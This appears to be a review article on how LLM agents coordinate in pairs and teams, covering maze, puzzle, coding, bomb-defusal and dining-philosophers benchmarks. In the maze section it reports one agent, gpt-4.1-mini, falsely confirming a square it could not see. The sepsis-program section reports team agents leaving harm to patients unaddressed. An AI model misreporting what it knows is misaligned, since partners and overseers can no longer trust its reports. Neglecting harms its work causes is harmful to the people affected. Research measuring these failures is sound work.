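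The gap between pairs and solo agents was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents struggle to handle technical problems and coordination at once. Some of this may have a simpler explanation. Solo agents rarely succeed on the hardest tasks, so pairs can't do much worse, and both may do well on the easiest ones.

In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

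### Do better models close the gap?

On the 32 puzzle tasks, pairs appear to have mostly done worse than one agent working alone. Sun and colleagues report that the weakest models lost about half of their solo score in pairs, and that the loss shrank steadily as models became more capable. However, their chart sorts the models by their overall average in the study, apparently without an outside measure of capability, so the steady trend is partly a result of the sorting. Even gpt-5 did worse in a pair, averaging 0.994 alone and 0.932 with a copy of itself.

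The trend is also little help in predicting how a new model will do. Sun and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates the gap from features of the dialogue, such as its length and how often the agents agree. When they tested it on a language model that was not in the data used to fit it, it still predicted which tasks would have larger gaps, but not how large those gaps would be.

In the coding tasks, there is no clear trend between how well a model works alone and how much of that performance it keeps in pairs. Khatua and colleagues calculated the share of solo performance each model kept, adjusting for task difficulty. GPT-5 kept 64%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 60% and MiniMax-M2 46%. Qwen3-30B, the weakest programmer of the five, kept the most, at 68%, but it completed so few tasks alone that its performance had little room to fall. MiniMax-M2's result is more informative, because it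 did much better than Qwen3-Coder-30B when each worked alone but about the same in pairs.

#### Size and distillation

In the maze study, larger models and those that reason at length before answering generally did better in pairs. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, does particular harm. They propose that imitation passes on the larger model's knowledge but loses some of its ability to collaborate. The weighted outcome fell from 0.99 for gpt-5 pairs to 0.38 for gpt-5-nano pairs, and from 0.84 for gemini-2.5-pro to 0.36 for gemini-2.5-flash-lite.

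The best evidence for this idea is grok-3-mini, which its developer reportedly built for its size instead of distilling it from a larger model. In pairs, it solved 82% of mazes, while the larger grok-3 solved 13%.

Other models fit the idea less well. The researchers list gpt-5-mini as distilled, yet its pairs had a weighted outcome of 0.86 and solved 67% of the mazes, while pairs of claude-haiku-3.5, which they list as probably not distilled, solved only 1%. Distilled models also tend to be small, so the effects of distillation and size are hard to separate here. A better test would compare distilled and ordinary models of the same size that do equally well alone.

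#### Larger mazes and other tasks

A gap between pairs and single agents can also disappear because the task is too easy to reveal it, so Davidson and colleagues tested larger mazes. Working alone, gpt-5 solved mazes of up to 12×12 perfectly, whether it had the whole map or the two partial ones. Its pairs did almost as well at 8×8 and 10×10, so gpt-5's good result was not limited to small mazes.

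The researchers also tested pairs of several other strong models on larger mazes, and all did considerably worse. Some of that decline may come from the difficulty of merging two partial maps, which most models also had trouble doing alone on mazes larger than 6×6. Still, a pair that does well on a 6×6 maze may do badly on an 8×8 one, and a small gap between pairs and single agents at one size is weak evidence of a small gap at the next.

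Changing the task can reveal a gap between pairs and single agents even in the strongest models, without larger mazes. In *AsymPuzl*, a puzzle for two agents with different views, GPT-5 and Claude-4.0 pairs reliably found the solution at every size by sharing everything they saw. That strategy works when an agent can put all its information into a message, but it works less well in programming, where each agent keeps changing its own code and would have to keep updating its partner. This may be why GPT-5 pairs could solve nearly every maze but completed only 58% as many coding tasks as a single GPT-5 agent.

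The problem persisted in late 2026, when Shi and colleagues wrote that current agents do not reliably combine what each of them sees into well-coordinated decisions. *TeamGym* (2026) compares one agent that has all the key facts with a team whose members each have some of them, and calls the difference in success rate the communication gap. In another condition, each member must first find its facts in longer documents. A model's solo performance with all the facts did not by itself predict how well its teams would communicate or find what they needed.

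None of these scores come from the strongest models of late 2026. The results for gpt-5 suggest that those models would have little trouble with a 6×6 maze, so the maze is no longer a good test of how well the best models work together. It is harder to predict whether they would do as well on tasks like those in CooperBench, where pairs of gpt-5 agents did much worse than one agent alone.

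## Agreeing on a move

An agreed move in the maze game takes five steps. One agent names a square and proposes moving there. Its partner checks the proposal against its own map and accepts it. Both agents then update where they think the pair is. A mistake at any step can lead the agents to agree on a move into a wall, or on a good move that only one of them thinks they have made.

Here is the small maze from earlier, now with numbered rows and columns:

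```
Full maze     Agent A     Agent B
    1234        1234        1234
  1 @.#.      1 @.??      1 @?#.
  2 #..#      2 ??.#      2 #.??
  3 .#..      3 .??.      3 ?#.?
  4 ..#*      4 ?.#*      4 .??*
```

Agent A first proposes a move to row 1, column 2, which is open on its map. Agent B cannot see that square, so it can only check that the square is next to the start. Both agents must agree on each move, but their maps overlap only at the start and the goal, so only one of them can check whether any other square is open. The partner's consent therefore adds little when the proposing agent can see the square, but it is the only safeguard against moving into a wall when the proposing agent cannot.

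### Naming the square

Suppose A writes "(1,2) is open", meaning row 1, column 2. If B puts the column first, it looks at column 1, row 2, where its map has a wall. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (4,4), are the same in either order, so agents that test their notation only on these squares will wrongly conclude that it matches. The route also partly hides the error, because four of its seven squares lie on the diagonal, where the order makes no difference. The other three, (1,2), (2,3) and (3,4), all become walls if B swaps the axes.

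B would therefore notice a problem early in this maze, but the problem can be harder to notice in other mazes. If 30% of the squares are walls, placed at random, a square and its mirror image across the diagonal have the same content 58% of the time. Most swapped references would then cause no visible contradiction, and the agents could make several moves before one of them objected.

Davidson and colleagues note that, of the two copies of grok-3 that read coordinates differently, the first also told its partner that both (1,2) and (2,1) were open. One of those squares was hidden on the first agent's map and was in fact a wall, so even if the agents had discovered the swapped axes, their reports would still have conflicted.

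A pair of claude-sonnet-4-5 agents made a similar mistake on a 7×7 street map. Sun and colleagues report that one agent listed eight walls but put six of them in different places from those on its own map. Swapping row and column corrects all six, and the other two lay on the diagonal, where the swap makes no difference. The partner, whose map had no walls, corrected some coordinates but never questioned the list, so the pair planned its route around walls in the wrong places. Sun and colleagues classify the list as invented information, but it is equally a naming error, because a partner that knew the column came first could have read those six walls correctly.

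### Proposing and checking

An agent can check a proposed move more easily if it already knows the notation, the pair's position and what the proposer can see. Davidson and colleagues compared the opening messages of o3 and gpt-4.1-mini. The o3 agent specified a coordinate system, stated its position, asked for missing information and suggested a next step. The gpt-4.1-mini agent explained the map's symbols but gave neither a coordinate system nor a clear starting position. Many of the smaller models, including gpt-4.1-mini and claude-haiku-3.5, tended not to share their maps and instead asked about individual squares as they went.

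Even when one agent makes a good proposal, the other agent's confirmation can be worthless. In one mixed pair, o3 wrote out its map, proposed moving down to a square it could see was open, and asked gpt-4.1-mini to confirm that it was open. gpt-4.1-mini replied that the square was open on its map too. This was probably untrue, because the program normally hides from one agent what it shows to the other. At least one agent must have misreported its map, because both listed the same neighbouring square as unknown, while the two maps together show every square.

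The move did no harm, but an agent that cannot see a square cannot confirm anything about it. The useful answer would have been "that square is hidden on my map". o3's request for confirmation of information it already had made an uninformed "yes" more likely.

### Four stages of checking

Sun and colleagues divide the work a pair should do before committing to an answer into four stages. The table gives the test for each stage and the number of failures, out of 700 that the researchers examined, that they assigned to it:

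| Stage | Test | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Every claim traces back to information that one of the agents had | 280 (40%) |
| Querying | At least one agent asks its partner for a specific fact | 81 (12%) |
| Integration | A message combines facts from both views before the decisive claim | 234 (33%) |
| Re-derivation | The receiving agent works through the answer again before either agent ends the dialogue | 105 (15%) |

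"Grounding" is narrower here than in Clark and Brennan's theory. A claim can pass the test even if the partner misunderstands it.

In one dialogue, two copies of gpt-4o-mini each had six clues to a logic puzzle about who lives in which house. They took turns sharing one clue per message and never asked each other for a specific fact. They got 1 of the 12 answers right.

Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted a 7×7 maze in four messages and never combined their maps. One agent proposed a step to the right, its partner repeated the proposal, the first agent agreed, and the partner ended the game. Their single move earned a score of 0.083.

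Another DeepSeek-V4-Pro pair did combine its maps, and the combined map showed a wall at (3,4). In the same message, the agent that drew this map proposed a route through (3,4), called that square open, and ended the game, so its partner had no chance to retrace the route and spot the contradiction.

#### Where the stages came from

The researchers first asked gpt-4o-mini to describe what went wrong in failed rollouts, without suggesting any kinds of failure. A program sorted the 700 descriptions into 16 clusters by the words they contained. The model then named each cluster under a rule against vague words such as "verification" and "communicate", which led to names like "moved without confirming layout". The researchers then assigned each cluster to one of the four stages, drawing on Clark and Brennan's account of how people establish understanding.

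The researchers derived the clusters from the data but took the stages largely from the theory, and some assignments of clusters to stages are debatable. For example, they count "failed to confirm wall layout" as a querying failure and "moved without confirming layout" as an integration failure, though the names describe almost the same behaviour. They also chose the number of clusters so that each would come mainly from one family of tasks, so the same mistake in a maze and in a schedule would tend to fall into different clusters. The counts in the table are only a rough guide to how common each problem is.

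The next step relied less on the clusters. A language model that had not seen them judged whether each same-model rollout passed the four tests. To check its judgements, four experts labelled 100 of the rollouts, half of them failures. The usual measure of agreement, kappa, is 0 when labellers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree:

| Stage | Agreement among experts | Agreement between the model and the expert majority |
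|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Querying | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Integration | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Re-derivation | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The experts agreed least about grounding. Sun and colleagues say this is because it is hard to find every invented detail in a long transcript, and because the judgment depends a lot on how strict the reader is.

#### How often the stages fail together

Of the failed rollouts, 67% missed at least two stages and 22% missed all four. Integration and re-derivation were the most closely linked stages. Among failures that missed either one, 67% missed both. It is hard for an agent to retrace a combined answer that neither agent has written down.

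Whether a pair integrated its information was the best single predictor of how much it lost compared with a solo agent. Re-derivation predicted the loss almost as well, but added almost nothing once integration was taken into account, so transcripts alone cannot separate their effects. Experiments that add a prompt clause for each stage are a better test, and a later section covers them.

Sun and colleagues call the four stages a cascade, because an early failure can ruin everything that follows. Invented facts fit this description well, since a pair can merge two maps and retrace its route perfectly but still hit a wall if one of the maps was wrong. A lack of querying fits less well, because partners that volunteer everything don't need to ask questions. In 14% of failed rollouts, querying was the only stage missing. In another 13%, the pair passed all four tests and failed anyway, so either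 the four stages don't cover every cause of failure or the judge overlooked some mistakes.

### Updating the shared position

After an acceptance, each agent has to record that the pair has moved. Suppose again that A proposes a step to the right, B agrees, and A agrees too. If B reads A's last message as a new proposal, the next step in the small maze would lead to row 1, column 3, a wall that only B can see. If B instead confirms again, the agents have entered an agreement loop.

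Coordinates make such a loop less dangerous, because an agent that repeats "let's move to (1,2)" is naming the same square again and not suggesting a second step. But the loop continues until one of the agents proposes the next square.

Davidson and colleagues found agreement loops while reading claude-sonnet-4's transcripts, but do not report how often they occurred. The model had an average weighted outcome of 0.48 with a copy of itself, and between 0.54 and 0.90 with gpt-4.1, gemini-2.5-flash or grok-3-mini. This difference would be expected if loops caused many of the failures, since a loop continues only while both agents keep confirming, and a partner that proposes the next move breaks it. However, the comparison is weak evidence. All three partners also did better than claude-sonnet-4 when paired with copies of themselves, and some claude-sonnet-4 pairs failed because the agents split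 up to explore the maze separately.

### Do pairs that share more do better?

Individual dialogues cannot establish how much these habits matter overall. Davidson and colleagues therefore sampled 50 rollouts from each of 53 pairings, some same-model and some mixed, involving 13 models. Language models labelled what the agents did in each dialogue, and the researchers combined some of the labels into a grounding score:

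grounding score = (*R* + *n*) / 8

Here *n* is the pair's total after each agent earns one point for aligning on the start and goal, one for sharing its map, and one for trying to merge the two maps, so it can be at most 6. *R* is 2 if the agents merged their maps at the outset, 1 if they did so gradually, and 0 if they never did. If both agents aligned on the start and goal and shared their maps, but only one tried to merge them, and did so gradually, the score would be (1 + 5)/8, or 0.75.

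The grounding score had a correlation of 0.69 with the weighted outcome across the 53 pairings. Rollouts in which the agents planned more than three moves ahead averaged a weighted outcome of 0.75, compared with 0.47 for those in which they decided step by step.

The two findings are connected, because an agent needs information from both maps to plan a reliable route. The researchers estimated how much planning helped at different levels of grounding, after adjusting for factors such as the models' strength and family, the difficulty of the maze and the length of the messages:

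estimated benefit of planning ≈ −0.04 + 0.28 × grounding score

The estimate is slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero when the grounding score is 0, and rises to 0.24 when the score is 1. An agent planning a long route without its partner's half of the map mostly has to guess.

All of this evidence is observational, so it does not show that sharing maps caused the better results. Strong models are more likely both to share their maps and to navigate well, and the researchers adjusted for strength using three groups they had defined themselves. They calculate that a single unmeasured factor with a moderate influence could weaken the estimated effect of grounding through planning. When they repeated the analysis with labels from another model, the effects were in the same direction but smaller.

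Cause and effect may also run in the other direction. A pair that ends its game after four messages has had little time to share anything, so an early failure can produce a low grounding score.

How much an agent needs to say also seems to depend on its partner. Copies of gemini-2.5-pro wrote short messages to each other and still averaged 0.84. When gemini-2.5-pro opened the dialogue with the much weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the pair averaged 0.54. The less capable but wordier gemini-2.5-flash reached 0.71 with the same partner. This fits well with Clark and Brennan's idea that people establish only as much common ground as their current purposes require, though gemini-2.5-pro apparently failed to adjust to a partner that required more.

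### Who disagrees, and about what

An agent that finds a problem must object for its check to be useful. Agents disagreed in about half of the rollouts that Davidson and colleagues labelled. Some disputes were factual, about what a square contained or whether a move was legal. Others were about notation or which way to go.

Same-model pairs disagreed less than mixed pairs, with 0.60 times the odds. At that ratio, if a mixed pair disagreed in 66% of its rollouts, a same-model pair would disagree in about 54%. When same-model pairs disagreed, they were less likely than mixed pairs to dispute facts and about as likely to dispute notation or strategy.

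Among rollouts with a disagreement, factual disputes were most likely when a model of medium strength, such as gpt-4.1 or grok-3, opened the dialogue. The odds were about 40% lower with either a strong or a weak opener. The researchers suggest that strong models may leave less room for confusion, while weak models may object less. When the second model was strong, the odds of a dispute about notation or strategy were 1.61 times those with a medium model. Google's models had the highest odds of a factual dispute as openers, nearly twice those of Anthropic's.

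These figures are also observational. Agreement between the two models that labelled the disputes was fairly good for factual disputes (kappa = 0.70) but lower for the others (0.48).

A low rate of disagreement can mean that a pair makes few mistakes or that it catches few of them. Objections do not always help, either. In one dialogue between two copies of gemini-2.5-flash, an agent proposed a route that jumped over a square, and its partner correctly pointed out that this was illegal. In another, gemini-2.5-flash misread its own map and described the square (3,2) as open. When gpt-4.1 shared its map, gemini-2.5-flash wrongly corrected it, and gpt-4.1 accepted the correction but suggested proceeding with caution.

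Agents could settle most of these arguments if they knew which of them could see the disputed square. Once both have confirmed that they mean the same square, the agent that has it on its map should usually prevail. If they instead defer to whichever agent sounds more certain, they may side with the one that cannot see the square.

### The same move for different reasons

Agents can also agree too soon because they favour the same move for different reasons. Suppose the pair in the small maze stands at row 2, column 3. A favours moving down because it can see a wall to the right, while B favours it because it can see that the square below is open. Neither agent can see what the other is relying on, and "let's move down" doesn't convey it.

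Shi and colleagues prove that when agents exchange only their preferred actions, they can lose such information for good, however long they talk. In their example, Alice and Bob have to choose between 0 and 1. The right choice depends partly on three bits, *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Alice sees *b*₁ and *b*₃, and Bob sees *b*₂. The probability that 1 is the right choice is

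*p* = 0.5 + 0.20*b*₁ + 0.15*b*₁*b*₂ + 0.10*b*₁*b*₂*b*₃

Each term after the first multiplies in one more bit. The product is positive if an even number of the bits are −1 and negative if an odd number are, which is why Shi and colleagues call the problem "chained parity". When *b*₁ is +1, there are four possibilities:

| *b*₂ | *b*₃ | *p* | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.75 | 1 |
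| −1 | −1 | 0.65 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.45 | 0 |

Alice speaks first. She does not know *b*₂, so the last two terms average out to zero for her. She puts the probability at 0.70 and announces "1". From this, Bob can infer that *b*₁ is +1. His estimate is 0.85 if *b*₂ is +1 and 0.55 if it is −1, so he announces "1" in both cases. Alice learns nothing about *b*₂ from his answer and repeats "1".

They now agree completely, but if *b*₂ is −1 and *b*₃ is +1, the better choice was 0. The same thing happens in reverse when *b*₁ is −1. A quarter of the time, the pair chooses differently from someone with all the information. Further rounds would not help, because every message would repeat what Alice's first answer revealed.

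If Bob instead reports his probability, 0.55, Alice can work out that *b*₂ is −1. She combines this with *b*₃, gets 0.45, and switches to 0. Shi and colleagues prove that exchanging exact probabilities in this kind of problem lets the agents use one new bit per round until they have used them all. Small neural networks they trained on the task behaved much as the theorem predicts.

The pair that exchanges only actions makes the worse choice in a quarter of cases, but this lowers its overall accuracy only slightly, to 70% from the 72.5% that someone with full information would reach. The loss is small because in those cases the better choice is right only 55% of the time and the worse one 45%. It depends on the weights, and could be larger in problems where a late piece of information matters more.

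The theorem assumes that agents reason perfectly and that their messages contain only an action. Agents in the maze game can explain their choices, so the result applies most directly to bare acceptances such as "agreed, down". Asking real models for probabilities only partly solves the problem, because the numbers they report often need correction before a partner can rely on them.

### When discussion corrects mistakes

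Talking to a partner can improve or worsen a decision. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects. In one of their tasks, two agents plan a menu, and each has part of the information about the available ingredients and the guests' tastes. Each agent estimates the full situation from its own information and the dialogue, works out a proposal, and then either accepts the current proposal or sends its partner another message. The agents have at most six rounds. A menu that breaks a constraint, for example by requiring missing ingredients, scores 0, and the best possible menu scores 100.

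The results depended heavily on the model. Pairs of GPT-5.1 agents averaged 96, almost the same as the 97 that one GPT-5.1 agent scored with all the information. Pairs of GPT-4.1-mini agents averaged 12, compared with 95 for one agent, mainly because only 13% of the pairs' menus were feasible, whereas all of the single agent's were. When the guests' tastes came as incomplete written descriptions, even GPT-5.1 pairs scored only 56, compared with 91 for one agent.

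A second task had three agents divide up jobs that needed limited resources. One of them, the leader, made the final decision, so this task did not require everyone's consent. Wang and colleagues also ran a version in which every agent had all the information, which isolates the effect of discussion:

| Model | One agent, all information | Team, all information | Team, divided information |
|---|---|---|---|
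| GPT-5.1 | 91.7 | 95.5 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 87.8 | 53.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.5 | 79.5 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40.5 | 55.0 | 49.7 |

Discussion helped all four models when the agents had the same information, and dividing the information between them hurt all four. For GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini, discussion helped more than dividing the information hurt, so their teams scored higher than a single agent. The researchers read some of these dialogues and found agents reconsidering and correcting earlier errors.

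The single agent had only one round to decide, however, so part of the benefit may come from extra attempts, which an agent could also get by reviewing its own work. The researchers also switched off the models' internal reasoning, which may have left more mistakes to correct through discussion, and stronger models have since appeared.

Some agents did not follow good advice. In another version of the job task, the agents could use a program that calculated the best plan from their estimate of the situation. The program's final suggestions for GPT-5.1 averaged 96.7, but GPT-5.1 never adopted one exactly, and its own decisions averaged 76.1.

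### Checking less in a team

An agent may also check less when others share the work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers in *Aligning AI Teams*. They used five Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview, and every agent in a team ran on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets on the test data, so the agents had to choose between them.

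Programs written by teams of Mythos Preview agents had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single agent. The difference was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and no more than about 5 for the other two models.

To find out why, another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of nine Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than single agents, despite having more opportunities. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that agents kept to their own part of the program and left problems with the whole to someone else.

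Across the five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 percentage points. It fell to 18 after the researchers adjusted for testing, to 17 after they added noticing harm, and to 4 after they added attempts to fix it. Together, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the advantage. Most of the reduction came at the last step, which suggests that teams lost more by failing to act on problems than by failing to look for them. But the behaviours are closely related, so the share each one explains depends on the order in which the researchers added them. The model that labelled the transcripts also had information on how well each program had done, which could have influenced its labels despite instructions to prevent this.

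The explanation held up less well on a second task, which involved a program that recommends news articles while avoiding misinformation. Teams again checked less, but this consistently explained part of the difference in results only for Opus 4.7.

These teams differ from a pair in a maze because they were larger, their goals conflicted, and the programmers could not message each other in the basic setup. But the researchers also tested a setup close to the agreement rule, in which a reviewer had to approve each programmer's work before it counted as finished. This did not reliably bring teams up to the level of a single agent, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole program. The most reliable change was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to edit any part of it, and to have the manager write down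 the safety requirements at the start.

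## Turn-taking: who proposes, who follows and who waits

In the maze game, the agents always take turns speaking, but the rules don't specify which one proposes a move. One agent could propose every move while the other checks, they could alternate proposing, or each could wait for the other to propose.

Davidson and colleagues list this among the game's challenges and ask whether agents of unequal ability can recognise which of them is stronger and let it lead. In many of their mixed pairs, the result depended heavily on which agent spoke first.

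### The advantage of a strong opener

The table gives the average weighted outcome for six mixed pairs in both orders, with the share of mazes solved in brackets. The stronger model is the one that did better when paired with a copy of itself.

| Stronger model | Weaker model | Stronger model opens | Weaker model opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | gpt-4.1-mini | 0.77 (52%) | 0.62 (31%) |
| grok-3-mini | gpt-4.1-mini | 0.74 (63%) | 0.42 (18%) |
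| gpt-5-mini | gpt-5-nano | 0.65 (33%) | 0.45 (19%) |
| grok-3-mini | claude-sonnet-4 | 0.90 (82%) | 0.76 (57%) |
| o3 | gpt-4.1 | 0.76 (48%) | 0.76 (48%) |
| gemini-2.5-pro | gemini-2.5-flash | 0.77 (70%) | 0.85 (78%) |

In the top four rows, the difference in weighted outcome is too large to attribute to chance. But the order made no difference for o3 and gpt-4.1, and the two Gemini models did slightly better when the weaker one went first, though within the margin of error.

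Pairs of o3 and gpt-4.1-mini did worse when gpt-4.1-mini, the weaker model, spoke first. Two copies of o3 averaged 0.88. Replacing the second speaker with gpt-4.1-mini lowered the average by 0.11, while replacing the first speaker lowered it by 0.26.

### Copying the first message

Davidson and colleagues suggest that the second speaker copies the first speaker's format and way of planning. When o3 speaks first, it tries to establish the whole map. In a dialogue that gpt-4.1-mini started, o3 still suggested coordinates but focused on the next step.

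The copying also works in the other direction. When o3 spoke first, gpt-4.1-mini adopted its row-and-column notation and confirmed what the map's symbols meant. Agents also tended to adjust their message length to their partner's. The Glasgow players copied each other's descriptions too, which helped them settle on a shared scheme. Copying is less useful when the first speaker's approach is poor.

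The evidence that copying causes the order effect comes from a few dialogues. A better test would keep the opening model the same and change only the format of its first message. A simpler explanation may be that the second speaker is just answering the question it received, since a question about one square invites an answer about only that square. In the dialogue that o3 opened, it asked about the squares near its proposed move and along two edges of the maze, and gpt-4.1-mini listed many of them.

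Under either explanation, the agent that speaks first influences how much the pair shares early on. Relay inference uses this by having a stronger model write the opening turns before a weaker one takes over.

### Why a veto does not rescue the pair

The agreement rule lets o3 refuse any move, whichever agent proposes first. Davidson and colleagues were therefore surprised that pairing a strong model with weaker partners did not work as well as pairing it with a copy of itself.

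The veto is limited because the strong agent sees only half the map. If the weaker partner misreads a square that the strong agent can't see, the strong agent has no grounds to object unless the partner has already shared that part of its map correctly.

A veto also cannot replace a plan. It can stop a pair from moving into a wall that the strong agent knows about, but the pair still has to work out where to go instead. If the agents discuss only the next square, they can make a series of legal moves that ends in a dead end neither of them foresaw.

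The results for grok-3-mini support this view. Davidson and colleagues note that it challenged incorrect moves instead of deferring to weaker partners. Even so, its pairing with gpt-4.1-mini averaged only 0.42 when gpt-4.1-mini opened, about the same as the 0.39 of two gpt-4.1-mini agents. The mixed pair did solve 18% of the mazes, compared with 1% for two gpt-4.1-mini agents, so grok-3-mini helped some pairs finish.

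### Waiting too long and acting too soon

An agent that follows can also fail by waiting when it should act, or by acting before it has an answer. Li, An and Du (2026), in *Sanzaru*, counted both errors in a game about defusing a bomb. Three agents play, and each is named after what it cannot do:

- **Deaf** sees the bomb and can speak, but cannot hear.
- **Mute** has the manual, but can communicate only with hand symbols.
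- **Blind** can cut the wires and hear, but cannot see.

In the simplest puzzle, the colour of a light determines which wire to cut. Deaf tells Mute the colour. Mute looks it up and signals the answer to Deaf, using symbols whose meanings the team has to decide. Deaf then tells Blind which wire to cut. Blind can cut without anyone's formal consent, but a wrong cut loses the game.

Each agent takes one turn per round. The program normally picks the order at random and then keeps it. Agents who act after the sender receive a message in the same round, and those who act before the sender receive it in the next. Once the team has a code, the whole relay takes at least two rounds if Deaf acts before Blind, and at least three if Blind acts first. Teams have 8 to 24 rounds, depending on the puzzle, but do not know the limit.

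#### One agent against three

Li and colleagues gave one GPT-5.6-Luna agent all the views, the manual and the cutters, and it solved 90% of the puzzles. Three copies with divided roles solved 41% of the same puzzles. The teams had some general hints that the solo agent did not, but teams without hints also solved 41%.

Much of this gap arises because a team also has to invent a code and pass information through it, rather than because its members take turns. The effect of turns is clearer in puzzles with a flashing light. The light changes colour every round, and the cut must match its colour at that moment. If Deaf reports the colour in round 1 and Blind cannot cut until round 3, Mute has to look up the colour the light will have in round 3. The solo agent solved all of these puzzles, while the GPT-5.6-Luna teams solved 11%. Across the seven models in the study, teams made an out-of-date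 cut in 107 of the 232 games they lost on these puzzles.

A team can also use its turns inefficiently. In one lost game, Deaf asked about one wire per round and Mute answered yes or no, so the team ran out of rounds. In another, Mute spelled out three colours in Morse code in a single turn. The two had not agreed to use Morse code, but Deaf recognised it, and the team finished in three rounds.

#### Hesitation and impatience

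The seven models' teams lost 771 games in total. Li and colleagues assigned each loss to the error that decided it. They counted *hesitation* when an agent had a correct instruction for at least two of its own turns and asked for confirmation instead of acting. They counted *impatience* when an agent acted before any answer existed. Hesitation decided 83 games and impatience 26, which together make up 14% of the losses. The balance differed between models:

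| Models | Games lost | Lost through hesitation | Lost through impatience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash and Claude-Sonnet-5 | 234 | 46 | 1 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, GPT-5.6-Terra, GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash | 537 | 37 | 25 |

GPT-5.6-Terra's teams lost only 2 of their 97 games to either error. GLM-5.3-Flash's teams lost as many games to these two errors as to all failures of communication.

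The counts understate how often agents waited or rushed, because they leave out games the team won and games in which another error was decisive. Language models assigned the categories, though three of them working separately agreed fairly well (kappa = 0.83), and a person reviewed nearly all the cases on which they disagreed.

Asking once for confirmation is sensible when a mistake is fatal, and Li and colleagues did not count it as hesitation. Agents had more reason to hesitate when text on the bomb, such as a sign forbidding the required cut, contradicted the manual. In those puzzles, hesitation accounted for about three times its usual share of losses.

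#### The trade-off between waiting and rushing

Telling agents who should go first does not always help them coordinate. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Luna teams a detailed procedure in which the agent called Deaf had to invent the code while the others waited. Compared with teams that had no hints, losses from wrong actions fell from 62 to 37 out of 216 games, but losses from running out of rounds rose from 66 to 134. The success rate fell from 41% to 21%. The procedure itself may have been poor, so this result does not show that assigning a leader is always harmful.

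More reasoning before each turn also changed the balance. Qwen-3.8-Flash teams played 216 games at each of three settings:

| Reasoning allowed | Games won | Lost by a wrong action | Lost by running out of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 97 | 75 |
| Up to 4,096 tokens | 31% | 109 | 41 |
| Unlimited | 60% | 27 | 60 |

With limited reasoning, teams ran out of rounds less often but took more wrong actions. With unlimited reasoning, they took far fewer wrong actions but ran out of rounds more often than with limited reasoning. Claude-Sonnet-5 played without this kind of reasoning, so its tendency to hesitate may not carry over to other settings. The study also did not test the most capable models available.

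### Acting at the same moment

The agents in both games take turns, so each can see what its partner just said. Agents that act at the same time have to predict each other's choices. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) studied this in *DPBench* using the dining philosophers problem, a classic computer science exercise.

Five agents sit around a table, with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs the forks on both sides to eat. At each timestep it can take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it holds or wait. If all five take their left fork at once, each holds one fork and needs the one its neighbour is holding. They are deadlocked until one of them releases its fork.

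The researchers compared groups that acted simultaneously with groups that acted one agent at a time. Each group consisted of copies of one model, with no messages between them. The table shows the share of runs that deadlocked, from 20 or 30 runs per condition:

| Agents | Acting simultaneously | Acting one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
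| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Random choices | 13% | 0% |

When all agents acted at once, no model clearly did better than agents choosing at random. Random agents rarely all make the same choice, and they sometimes release a fork for no reason, whereas agents that reason in the same way from the same position are more likely to reach for the fork on the same side.

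Taking turns did not help Claude Opus 4.5. In its failed runs, agents spent about 36% of their actions waiting and most of the rest trying to take unavailable forks. These groups ran out of time without anyone eating, which the researchers also counted as deadlock.

The deadlock rate is a rough measure of coordination. A run counts as deadlocked as soon as every fork is taken and no agent holds two, even if an agent might have released one on its next turn. A rate of 0% also does not mean that every agent ate. When five Gemini 2.5 Flash agents acted one at a time, they together averaged fewer than two meals in 30 timesteps.

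#### Changing the protocol

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most. All the groups in this table acted simultaneously:

| Condition | Runs that deadlocked |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, no messages | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| Memory of the last three timesteps, no messages | 85% |
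| Prompt to predict what neighbours will do | 5% |
| Prompt to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 0% |
| Prompt with a different first fork for odd and even seats | 0% |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% |

The rule for odd and even seats makes neighbours behave differently. Even-numbered agents take the right fork first, and odd-numbered agents take the left. Two pairs of neighbours then reach for the same fork, and only one agent in each pair gets it. After the first timestep, three agents hold a fork and two forks remain free, and two agents can eat at the next timestep.

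Waiting at random also prevents deadlock, but it wastes turns. Groups prompted to wait this way averaged 0.275 meals per timestep, compared with 0.733 for groups with the seating rule.

The researchers suggest that one round of messages is too short for the agents to divide up the roles. If all five announce that they will take their left fork, they discover the conflict but have no chance to resolve it. After three rounds, the agents did what they had said they would do 76% of the time.

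The two setups may differ in more than the number of rounds, though. In the prompt printed for a single round, the agent sends its message in the same reply as its action. In the prompt for several rounds, agents are asked to share a plan and say what they would like their neighbours to do before anyone acts. Discussing the action first may matter as much as the extra rounds.

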